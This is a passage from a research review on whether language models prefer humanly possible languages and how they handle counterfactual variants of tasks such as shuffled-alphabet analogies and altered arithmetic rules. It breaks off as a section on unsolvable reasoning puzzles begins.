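The study trained GPT-2 small and a masked model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, on about 100 million words of Wikipedia per language. By the end of training, perplexity was significantly worse than for the natural language in only one of the ten cases, English with verb and object reversed. Across training as a whole, all five altered versions of English were significantly harder than ordinary English, but no altered version of Japanese was harder than ordinary Japanese.

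Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test, which gave a clearer result. They showed each model two versions of a sentence that differed only in the order of the altered words, and checked whether the model gave the higher probability to the order it had been trained on. All the models scored far above chance, but in all ten cases the models trained on the natural languages scored higher over the course of training.

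The final comparisons used six pairs of models for each alteration, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in the chosen test was 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. A difference could reach significance only if all six pairs differed in the same direction, so the nine other results are weak evidence that no difference existed. The comparisons over the whole of training overstate the evidence because they treat 12 checkpoints of the same model as separate observations.

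The altered text also contained mistakes, because a program had to work out the grammar of each sentence before rearranging it. When people checked the English sentences in which a form of "be" should swap places with what follows it, only 59% of the program's swaps were right, and it had made only 54% of the swaps it should have. In a sentence beginning "he was active in", for example, it moved "was" only past "active" instead of to the end of the sentence. For most other alterations, both figures were near or above 80%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such noise could explain some or even all of their findings, since inconsistent text is harder to learn whatever its grammar, but they point out that most of the altered languages ended up about as predictable as the originals.

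### Why the verdicts differ

| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Training text | about 10 million words, same content in each language | 90 million tokens, separate Wikipedia text for each language | about 100 million words, separate Wikipedia text for each language |
| Alterations | eight shuffles, one reversal | two shuffles, two reversals, one swap, one displaced marker | five unusual word orders |
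| Baseline | unaltered text | unaltered text, or text with the same added marker | text with punctuation removed but word order intact |
| Tokens | a ready-made tokenizer for each language, mostly splitting words into pieces | words separated by spaces | the same method for natural and altered text |
| Measures | perplexity, preference between word orders | perplexity | perplexity, preference between word orders, grammar tests |

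Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations. All nine alterations in the 12-language study reorder tokens throughout the sentence. In the nine-language study, the swap moves two tokens and the displaced marker moves only one token per verb, so either change would barely affect average perplexity. Counting wins and losses gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing at about an hour per model, which is consistent with one run for each of their 81 sets of text. With one run each, the random starting weights could easily determine which of two nearly identical curves is lower.

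The results on full reversal do contradict each other, because both teams tested it on English and Italian and got opposite results. Ziv and colleagues list several technical differences that might be responsible, including their tokenizer, the amount of text and how the learning rate changes early in training. But they argue that a sound measure of a model's preferences shouldn't depend on such choices. That is a fair objection to any conclusion drawn from small gaps, including their own examples of GPT-2 preferring an impossible language.

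Both teams also found that natural languages as a group are not easier than impossible ones. Yang and colleagues found that Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled within groups of three tokens. They trained a simple classifier to separate natural from impossible languages by perplexity, and it scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered forms. Russian and Italian, natural or altered, were harder than every version of the other seven languages.

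They conclude that GPT-2 does not separate possible from impossible languages, but their test could miss a consistent preference for the possible ones. Suppose two languages have perplexities of 30 and 60, and an impossible alteration adds 3 to each. The alteration makes both languages harder, yet the variance between the languages is 225 and the variance between each language and its altered form is only 2.25. The separate Wikipedias also differ in content, and a tokenizer that treats each spaced word as a unit is likely to make languages with many word forms harder to predict. Comparing each language with its own altered form avoids both problems.

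### Information locality

In both the original experiments and the 12-language study, shuffles did more damage the further they moved tokens from their usual neighbours. This fits the idea that models have a bias towards information locality. Locality depends on how much nearby words help to predict each other, and the standard measure of that help is mutual information. For a token W and its context C,

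I(W; C) = H(W) − H(W | C)

H(W) is the uncertainty about the token without the context, and H(W | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the context is known. If a verb marker is singular half the time and plural half the time, H(W) is one bit. If the subject determines the marker, H(W | C) is zero, so the subject carries one bit of information about the marker. Moving the marker four words to the right doesn't change the amount of information, but it puts the marker further from the subject.

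Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a scale. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about a token given only the m − 1 tokens before it. Reordering a text does not change how common each token is, so a rise in m-local entropy means that the nearest tokens have become less informative. With three preceding tokens, or m = 4, they obtained these values for newspaper English:

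| Version of English | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| ordinary order | 2.92 |
| whole sentence reversed | 2.98 |
| shuffled within groups of 3 | 3.68 |
| tokens in even positions first, then the rest | 3.76 |
| shuffled within groups of 7 | 4.03 |
| one fixed random order for each sentence length | 4.60 |

They made 124 versions of the text, each with about 5 million tokens, and trained a small transformer and a recurrent network on each. Every alteration was reversible and kept sentence length the same, so a perfect predictor would have done equally well on all the versions, but the networks did better on some than on others. Differences in 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss between versions, for both kinds of network.

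In a second experiment, Someya and colleagues generated 225 artificial languages from random automata. Because the automata produce each symbol with a set probability, they could calculate each language's local entropy exactly. Again, both kinds of network fell further short of the ideal predictor on languages with higher local entropy.

The table helps explain the disagreement over reversal. Reversing a sentence leaves every word next to its old neighbours, so local entropy hardly changes. The gap between the original and reversed languages should therefore be small, and could easily go either way in a single run. Bowers and Mitchell object that hard impossible languages are merely complex or random. This is also easier to test now, because the shuffles in the table add no randomness and local entropy measures at least one kind of complexity exactly.

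Some results fit less well. In the nine-language study, swapping neighbouring tokens hurt GPT-2 most consistently, although the shuffle with a fixed order for each sentence length should have been the hardest alteration in every language. The large gap for reversed English in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* is also unexpected, because local entropy predicts almost no penalty for reversal. Reversed English even had a higher loss than a version in which negation followed a parity rule (1.63), although each figure comes from a single training run.

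Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They estimated the local entropy of English with an n-gram model, so their first experiment shows that text hard for a very simple local predictor is also hard for a neural network. Shuffling also breaks up constituents, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the links between neighbouring words weaken. Researchers therefore needed languages without constituents to test whether distance matters by itself.

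### Interleaved sequences

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) builds such languages from six symbols, a to f, arranged in a circle so that a follows f. Each sequence consists of groups of three symbols. The first symbol of a group is random, and a fixed pair of steps around the circle determines the other two. Starting from b, steps of one and one give "bcd". Starting from a, steps of two and two give "ace", and starting from c, steps of three and three give "cfc".

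Here are three sequences made in this way, each with two groups:

- steps of one and one: b c d a b c
- steps of two and two: a c e f b d
- steps of three and three: c f c a d a

For the control language, the researchers join the sequences end to end:

b c d a b c a c e f b d c f c a d a

For the "2-back" language, they interleave them, taking the first symbol of each sequence, then the second symbol of each, and so on:

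b a c c c f d e c a f a b b d c d a

In the control language, the symbol just before a predictable one is enough to predict it. In the 2-back language, the fourth symbol, c, depends on the b three places earlier. The two symbols in between belong to the other sequences and give no help. In general, a k-back language interleaves k + 1 sequences, and

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for every n ≤ k

where Cₙ is the block of n symbols just before W. A model that looks back no more than k places can only guess.

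The two languages contain the same symbols in a different order, so they are equally predictable in principle. Only one symbol in three is random, with six equally likely values, so the lowest possible average loss is (ln 6)/3, or about 0.6. Guessing every symbol would give ln 6, or about 1.79. All the dependencies in each k-back language also have the same length. In ordinary text, short dependencies are much more common than long ones, so a model might handle long ones badly only because they are rare in its training data.

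McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on about 100 million tokens of each language, for every k from 1 to 8, with three runs each. Every model came within 1% of the lowest possible loss, so distance did not limit what GPT-2 could eventually learn, but it did slow learning. The k-back models lagged well behind their controls during roughly the first 5,000 training steps, and the lag tended to lengthen as k rose. For long stretches they did no better than guessing, which never happened with the controls.

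The delay is surprising, because a transformer has no fading memory that would favour recent tokens. The researchers suspect that the delay comes from predicting text from left to right. They repeated the experiment with DeBERTa-v3, a masked model that predicts hidden symbols from the text on both sides. It learned the k-back languages about as quickly as the controls. Higher values of k slowed its learning slightly, but they also slowed its learning of the controls, presumably because both versions then contained more sequences to learn.

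DeBERTa-v3 also handles token positions differently from GPT-2, so the direction of prediction may not be the cause. Its task is also easier. It can work out a hidden symbol if either of the other two in the group is visible, and with 15% of symbols hidden, both are hidden only about 2% of the time. Interleaving increases distance, but it also requires the model to keep several overlapping patterns apart.

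Even so, the experiment complements the one Hunter proposed. In both the k-back languages and their controls, the useful symbol is a fixed number of places back, so the kind of rule stays the same while the distance grows. GPT-2 learned more slowly at longer distances, so the displaced verb marker could have been harder to learn even if counting caused no difficulty. Hunter's comparison would keep the distance the same and change the kind of rule. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difficulty, if any, comes from counting.

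GPT-2's eventual success suggests that distance may only delay learning. If so, some of the perplexity gaps in the earlier studies might have closed with longer training. *Scaling Makes It Possible* finds that fine-tuned models with billions of parameters handle possible and impossible languages similarly, which would fit that explanation, though six-symbol languages are very different from English.

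### Perplexity, preference and generation

Yang and colleagues also rearranged words within noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. They included orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun not found in any known language, such as the one in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". Perplexity gave no evidence that such orders were harder for GPT-2. All five rearranged versions had lower perplexity than the natural languages, although the difference was significant only in English.

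Imposing one strict order on every noun phrase probably lowered perplexity because it removed the exceptions found in real English, such as "a beautiful five days", and so made the text more predictable. Even a version that imposed the usual English order everywhere had lower perplexity than English. Unlike the reversible shuffles, this change altered how predictable the language was in principle, so perplexity could not show which order was easier to learn.

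They therefore compared how reliably each model preferred the order it had learned:

difference = (share of pairs in which the natural-language model prefers the natural order) − (share in which the altered-language model prefers the altered order)

If the first model is right in 98% of pairs and the second in 95%, the difference is 0.03. A positive difference means the models learned the natural order more reliably. For the two orders unknown in human languages, the difference was positive in all four languages. The same models thus showed a preference for human word orders by this measure but not by the other.

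Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, compared two other abilities, judging grammaticality and generating text, in GPT-2-style models trained on impossible versions of English. On BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, performance declined only gradually from one language to another, in line with information locality. But when the models generated text, they produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths.

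A small weakness in prediction can have a large effect on generation, because a model writing a sentence has to get every word right, and any mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. If one model chooses an acceptable word 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, with independent errors, they write acceptable ten-word sentences about 90% and 74% of the time, and acceptable fifty-word sentences about 60% and 22% of the time. A test in which the model picks the better of two finished sentences would not reveal the same difference, because the model never has to build on its own output.

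Janarthan and colleagues propose that impossible languages may be absent because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on. Hunter stresses that, in the conventional view in linguistics, a counting language is absent because no child would develop one in the first place, not because it would die out for lack of competent speakers. A model's trouble with long sentences is relevant to the first explanation but much less so to the second.

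Evelina Leivada and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study, cited by Ziv and colleagues, that the probabilities a trained model gives to individual sentences cannot distinguish possible from impossible language. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its content is, so a grammatical sentence about something strange can easily score lower than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary. Low probability is therefore a poor sign of impossibility. The study's conclusion is compatible with the finding that networks trained from scratch learn some languages faster than others, because learning speed is a different property.

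### Are transformers neutral learners?

Xu and colleagues argue that if further experiments did establish that models prefer human languages, this would be evidence about people. Transformers were not built specifically for language, and they also work well on images and protein sequences. If such a general learner prefers harmonic word orders, the preference does not require a bias specific to language, and people may have it for equally general reasons.

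Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, question whether an untrained network is as neutral as this argument requires. They describe language models as the product of two kinds of optimisation. Training adjusts the weights of one network, while over many years researchers have kept the designs that worked and dropped the rest, a process that resembles natural selection. An untrained network has seen no text, but its design may already suit language because people selected it partly for that purpose.

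A preference for local patterns could have come from how people chose model designs and training settings. Most of the useful information in real text is nearby, so people would tend to choose designs and settings that pick up local patterns quickly. A transformer's preference for human-like languages would then be partly a result of those choices, and weaker evidence that any general learner would share it.

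The argument also works against the opposite conclusion. Ziv and colleagues, including Chemla, suggest that GPT-2 lacks the innate biases that shape human languages. But if GPT-2's design has a history of its own, its failure to share a human preference doesn't show that people need a special language faculty to have that preference. Chemla and Nefdt add that the form of these models mathematically implies that they will learn some languages quite foreign to people, so a few such cases shouldn't be surprising.

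How much this weakens the inference depends on what researchers were selecting for. They wanted models that predict real text well and run efficiently on available hardware, and they had no reason to favour designs that fail on counting rules or unusual noun phrases. The design also works well on images and proteins, which is some evidence that it is not narrowly adapted to language. Researchers could test this by training several quite different designs, including some abandoned ones, on the same pairs of languages. A preference that appeared in all of them would be hard to attribute to selection. The contrast between GPT-2 and DeBERTa-v3 on the k-back languages suggests that at least the preference for locality may not be so widely shared.

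## Does a drop on an altered task show a narrow procedure or an added burden?

Hunter objected that the displaced verb marker changed two things at once, and the same objection applies to counterfactual tasks. Base 9 is less familiar than base 10, and adding in it may also take more work. Wu and colleagues interpret a fall in accuracy as a sign of a partly narrow procedure, which is right only if the altered task is about as hard as the original.

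A new rule can add steps. A model that adds in base 9 by converting to decimal has to make three conversions as well as doing the sum. The rule can also force a model to suppress a habit, such as carrying at ten, or use symbols that the model reads less well. Symbols alone can matter a lot. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested models on puzzles about how languages build their numerals. English, for example, leaves out the "plus" in "twenty-three". Models did much better when the missing operations were written in with familiar signs such as "+", and OpenAI's o1-mini reached the top of the scale. Unfamiliar symbols for the same operations did not reliably help.

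### Analogies between strings of letters

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter puzzles to study analogy in a simple setting. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3, which did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of problem. They concluded that GPT-3 had developed a capacity for analogy without being trained for it.

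The alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in any training text, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters to new places, or replaced it with an invented sequence of symbols. Every problem, including those in the ordinary alphabet, began with its alphabet written out in order, so the prompts were equally long.

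On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75.4% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. The difference was smaller on problems with a further complication, such as a second string in reverse order, where people solved 35.8% and GPT-4 solved 27.1%.

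Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when the reordering had moved one of the two letters. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models understood the alphabets but lacked a robust way of reasoning with them.

### One problem in a shuffled alphabet

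Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out the position of each letter, and that language models are bad at counting. They used an alphabet from an earlier critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, shown here in groups of five to make counting easier:

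xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The letter f is 7th and t is two places after it, so the answer is k w b t.

| Answer | What the solver probably did |
|---|---|
| k w b t | moved two places in the shuffled alphabet (correct) |
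| k w b z | moved one place in the shuffled alphabet |
| k w b h | moved two places in the ordinary alphabet |
| k w b m | replaced the last letter with m, as in the example |

The answer k w b h would be a sign of habit, while k w b z would point to a slip in counting.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that solving such problems requires knowing the letters' numerical positions. A solver who has to move one place can find the letter in the printed alphabet and read the next one. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed these puzzles not to involve arithmetic. Their argument is convincing for moves of one place, but for a move of two, the solver must at least notice the skipped letter.

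Solving an analogy requires recognising a relation (how is m related to v?) and then applying it (which letter stands in that relation to f?). Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks tested only the second skill. When Webb and colleagues tested the first, by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters up to two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that GPT-4 could apply a relation that it often failed to recognise.

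Webb and colleagues regard judging the interval as a counting task, separate from the analogy and done before it. But recognising how two things are related is arguably the central part of an analogy. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the test is meant to measure, which more scores will not settle.

### What the code condition shows

Webb and colleagues then let GPT-4 write and run programs. With this tool, it did about as well as their human participants. It solved 21.7% of the problems without the tool, and 22.5% when it had the tool but was told not to use it. GPT-4 wrote code to look up positions without being told to, and it used the code only for that.

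The preprint of this reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), gives more detail about a first run of 120 problems. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 60 problems with an interval of one and 30 of the 60 with an interval of two. It failed nine of the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the interval and wrongly assumed it was one. In the tenth, it used code and answered correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that misjudged intervals caused those failures.

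Some other failures arose because the problems allowed more than one defensible rule. Even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 problems that required it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, and 14 of the 20 that required sorting. Of these 34 errors, 22 fitted an alternative rule. For example, the change from x k l y w to x y l k w sorts the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. The scoring counted such answers as wrong, although a reasonable person could have given them.

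The comparison was also uneven at first, because plain GPT-4 was told to answer without explanation, while the version with code could reason at length. In the published reply, Webb and colleagues added a condition in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step without code, and it did better than plain GPT-4 but clearly worse than people or GPT-4 with code. Being able to reason step by step therefore explains some of the difference, and the code explains more.

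A more basic objection is that the code changes the problem by turning letters into numbers. Python counts from 0, so q a h v becomes 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m becomes 12, 13, 14, 17. Number sequences are very common in training text, so the problem GPT-4 solved may have been familiar. Webb and colleagues accept this description, but answer that people also solve strange problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 chose the new form by itself.

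That is a good defence of the model and its tool as a single system, and it shows that GPT-4's failures with letters did not come from a general inability to infer and apply a rule. But Lewis and Mitchell were asking whether GPT-4 could work directly with an arbitrary order, and the code condition does not show this. The method resembles adding in base 9 by converting to decimal, which gives the right answers but depends on a familiar system.

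### Changes that require no counting

Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments are harder to explain by counting. In one, the solver uses patterns in the rows and columns to fill a gap in a grid of digits. The gap is normally at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random place in one version and replaced the digits with other symbols in another.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
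|---|---|---|
| Digits, gap at the bottom right | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digits, gap anywhere | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 identified the position of the gap in all nine cases of a simple check, so it probably understood the format. Using symbols instead of digits hardly affected its performance, which is evidence against the idea that it could handle only digits.

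Moving the gap may still have added a burden that people don't face. Language models learn to predict the next item in a text, and the answer is the next item only if the gap comes last. When the gap comes earlier, the model has to write its answer after reading the rest of the grid. But a procedure that works only when the gap comes last is also narrow, so the two explanations overlap here.

In another experiment, GPT-4 and people chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 sets of stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. Swapping the answers adds no steps and changes no symbols, so an added burden is a poor explanation for GPT-4's drop. However, the sample is small, and a bias towards the first option is weak evidence about how GPT-4 handles analogies.

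### Competence and performance

Webb and colleagues rely on a distinction that linguists and psychologists have long made between competence (the ability a person or system has) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, although they can't yet say the names. A test that required speech would wrongly suggest that they didn't know the words.

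Hu and Frank apply this distinction to language models, separating a task's difficulty from its auxiliary demands. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand for reading. Using base 9 may change how hard the arithmetic is, and it also adds an auxiliary demand because the model has to keep track of an instruction.

They tested 13 open base models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same kind of digit grids. In one format the model had to write the answer. In the other, the researchers checked which of several listed answers it considered most probable. They measured the effect of the format as a difference in log odds:

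gap = ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(w / (1 − w))

Let c be the share of correct answers when a model chooses an answer, and w the share when it writes one. Suppose a small model gets 50% by choosing and 20% by writing, and a large one gets 90% and 80%. The gap in log-odds, logit(c) − logit(w), is 1.39 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one, so writing lowers the small model's accuracy more.

Hu and Frank found this pattern in most model families, but not in Pythia, where the gap stayed about the same at every size. The interaction between model size and format was statistically significant for three of the four abilities they studied, but not for the one tested with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. They also followed OLMo 7B through its training, and its ability on the grids could be seen earlier in the format with a list of answers.

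Part of the gap on the grids may come from guessing. A model that can't solve a grid can still pick the right answer from a list by chance, but it will rarely write the right answer by chance, so the list helps weak models most. Guessing can't explain the word prediction result, because that test compared the probabilities of the same word under two prompts.

None of these experiments changed a rule, so they don't show how much of a counterfactual drop comes from auxiliary demands. An appeal to competence can also excuse any failure, since every task has some demand to blame. Researchers can test this explanation by naming a specific demand, removing it and checking whether the score recovers. Webb and colleagues did this for counting, with the partial success described above.

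### Mathematics with false premises

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used this method to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics. They then tested the models on problems with a premise that contradicts ordinary mathematics or physics.

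Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems. For each original, it identified the main rule, invented a contrary one, rewrote the problem and worked out a new solution. An answer counted as correct only if it applied the new rule.

| Model | Ordinary problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 64.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 74.8% | 41.2% |

In one altered problem, the model had to count the divisors of 12. Since 12 is 2² × 3, the usual method adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, giving 3 × 2 = 6. The altered premise replaced the multiplication with addition, giving 3 + 2 = 5, but the model answered 6. Another problem defined speed as time divided by distance. For a car that travels 120 kilometres in two hours, the new rule gives 1/60, but the model answered 60. In a third, the premise put addition and subtraction before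 multiplication and division, but the model followed the usual order.

Extra steps can't explain these three errors, because the new calculations are no longer than the old ones. The wrong answers are also what the usual rules give, such as 89 for the base-9 sum 27 + 62. The models either ignored the premise or processed it but reverted to the usual rules.

Three selected examples don't show how many of the other errors were of this kind, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling them "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. The models also applied the new rule successfully in more than a third of the problems, which a model that could only recite the old rules would not have done.

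Flaws in the problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. But these criteria don't cover whether Gemini's own answers were right, and the published answer to the speed problem has the wrong units. It is in kilometres per hour, although time divided by distance gives hours per kilometre.

Chen and colleagues report no scores on the altered problems for the models before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether that training made the models more rigid. In a rough comparison by size, the larger model lost 33.6 percentage points (1.44 in log odds) and the smaller one lost 28.2 (1.16). If the kind of demand that Hu and Frank studied had caused the losses, the smaller model should have lost more. A stronger habit in the larger model would fit these results better, though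 two models are too few to establish a trend.

Extra steps can cause drops of a similar size when no rule has changed. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests counterfactual reasoning in the other sense, about what would have happened if an input had been different. Its programs contain a hidden number r. One of them returns r − x if x is 15 or less. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. The solver is told that the program returned −4 for x = 10 and asked what it would have returned for x = 20. The solver must first infer that r is 6, then calculate 6 × 20 = 120.

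In an easier version, the researchers reveal r and leave the program unchanged. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet had to infer r themselves. The code followed the ordinary rules of Python in both versions, so a large drop does not prove that a model relies on a narrow procedure. Reinforcement learning on such problems also improved smaller Qwen models' performance on kinds of program that the training did not include, which suggests that such training need not produce narrow procedures.

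When a new rule adds little work, a model may follow it fairly well. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and asked it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. The instruction largely removed the usual answer, at least in this one short sentence.

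No single explanation fits all of these results. Trouble with intervals accounts for part of GPT-4's difficulty with shuffled alphabets, while the published errors in mathematics look like habitual use of the old rule. A model that makes such errors may still have a general procedure and only sometimes revert to the old rule.

### What people do

People make such slips too, so a drop alone isn't enough to show a narrow procedure. In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, even though they can recognise colours. Lewis and Mitchell note that people also reason better about familiar content, and Webb and colleagues' participants did worse when the interval was two instead of one.

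Comparing the size of the drop in people and in models is therefore useful. On Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, changing the order of the alphabet hardly affected people but lowered the models' scores, which is good evidence of a difference. If the altered problems were much harder in themselves, people should have found them harder too. This argument is weaker for burdens that affect only models, such as difficulty counting items in a list.

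However, the people and the models were tested under different conditions. The participants first solved an example and saw the solution, while the models in the main comparison received no example. Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt with an example, but the models did better with a shorter prompt. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing down any reasoning. Human scores also depend on who takes part. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than Webb and colleagues' students on the simplest original problems.

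A change can also be less familiar to one group than to another. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) describes an experiment with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each group solved letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The researchers chose Greek because the children did not know it, but language models have seen plenty of Greek text. The invented list allows a fairer comparison because neither children nor models can have learned its order beforehand.

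### Reasoning models in 2026

The gap on letter strings has almost disappeared for at least one recent model. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test.

| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
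| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people averaged 51.5% on the problems with an interval of two. GPT-5.4 scored almost twice that.

Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so they could not measure a drop directly. But no model can score above 100%, which sets an upper limit:

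drop ≤ 100% − score on the altered task

The shuffled alphabet can have lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 0.8 percentage points at an interval of one and 2.7 at an interval of two. For GLM-5.3 the limits are 41.3 and 70.5 points, so its scores don't show whether the alphabet was the problem.

At an interval of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with low reasoning effort, about ten points less than with high effort. This fits the view that the model has a suitable procedure but needs enough reasoning to carry it out. Practice could also explain its high score, because the shuffled alphabet and its problems have been public since 2023. If they were in a model's training text, they no longer test how it handles an unfamiliar order. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, and testing a few newly shuffled ones would show whether earlier exposure matters.

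Several models did worst at repairing a sequence, which GPT-4 had always failed to do, even with code. At an interval of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these problems right but averaged about 75% on the other five types. The test accepts only one answer, so some of the model's errors may again have followed another defensible rule.

An added burden can also make a model reason more without making more errors. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of familiar games. One version of tic-tac-toe replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. The models played about as well as before, but used more reasoning on the harder disguises. They often recognised the game and could then have relied on remembered strategies. Because the disguises left the possible moves and outcomes unchanged, the experiment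 doesn't show how the models would handle a new rule.

Published tests of 2026 reasoning models on Wu and colleagues' tasks, such as base-9 addition and rotated maps, are hard to find. The gaps may well have narrowed on those tasks too, but success with one shuffled alphabet is not enough to show it.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

One way to test the burden explanation is to give the same help with the ordinary and the altered version. Let O and A be the scores on the two versions without help, and O′ and A′ the scores with it. The part of the drop that the help removes is

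(O − A) − (O′ − A′)

Suppose a model scores 90% on the original task and 40% on the altered one without help, and 95% and 85% with help. The help reduces the drop from 50 points to 10. If the scores with help were instead 95% and 45%, the drop would still be 50 points, so the burden that the help relieved would not be its cause. Webb and colleagues report results with code only for shuffled alphabets, so their experiment doesn't allow this comparison.

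The help should not turn the problem into a familiar one, as code did by replacing letters with numbers. Researchers could instead list each letter with the one that follows it (f is followed by z, z by t, and so on). The model would then not have to search the alphabet, but the problem would still be in letters.

Researchers could also measure each extra skill separately and predict the altered score. If a model solves 80% of ordinary analogies, recognises relations in the new alphabet 90% of the time and applies them 97% of the time, then with independent errors its expected score is

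0.80 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.70

A score near 70% would mean that the extra work accounts for the drop. If the score were 30%, there would have to be another cause, such as the model reverting to the ordinary alphabet, which should be visible in its wrong answers.

The letter-string test contains a partial control, because removing a repeated letter (changing m q q a t to m q a t) doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet. If a model also gets worse at this when the alphabet changes, difficulty counting positions can't be the only cause.

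Researchers can isolate habit by keeping the steps the same and changing only what the symbols suggest, as *Semantic Deception* (2025) does. Each prompt contains one of five additions in an invented notation, along with a dictionary for translating it. The model always has to translate and then add; only the symbols differ between dictionaries. If it does worse when the symbols have misleading meanings, the extra translation step can't be the reason.

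Designing a task that changes the rules but keeps the steps the same is more difficult. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the wording and structure of school mathematics problems but redefines the four arithmetic signs. In one example, a + b means a + b − 2. The problem contains the same number of operations, but each one takes more arithmetic. Swapping the meanings of "+" and "−" would change the rule without adding a calculation, although the model would still have to keep track of the swap.

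Researchers could also remove the unfamiliarity without changing the rest of the task. They could fine-tune a model to recite one shuffled alphabet, without showing it any analogies, and then test it on analogies in that alphabet and in another it had never seen. If it did well only in the practised alphabet, its method of solving analogies would be general enough to work with a new order, and its difficulty with the other alphabet would come from having to use an order it had only just read.

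## What do failures on unsolvable tasks measure?

A letter puzzle with a shuffled alphabet is harder but still has an answer. When a task has no answer, every model fails it, however well it reasons. Some researchers set such tasks on purpose to see what models do instead of solving them. In 2025 one team set some by accident, and in the debate that followed, researchers identified several reasons why a model can fail.

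### Four puzzles with adjustable difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, a team at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The team wanted puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules, and they chose four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There is one spare peg. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
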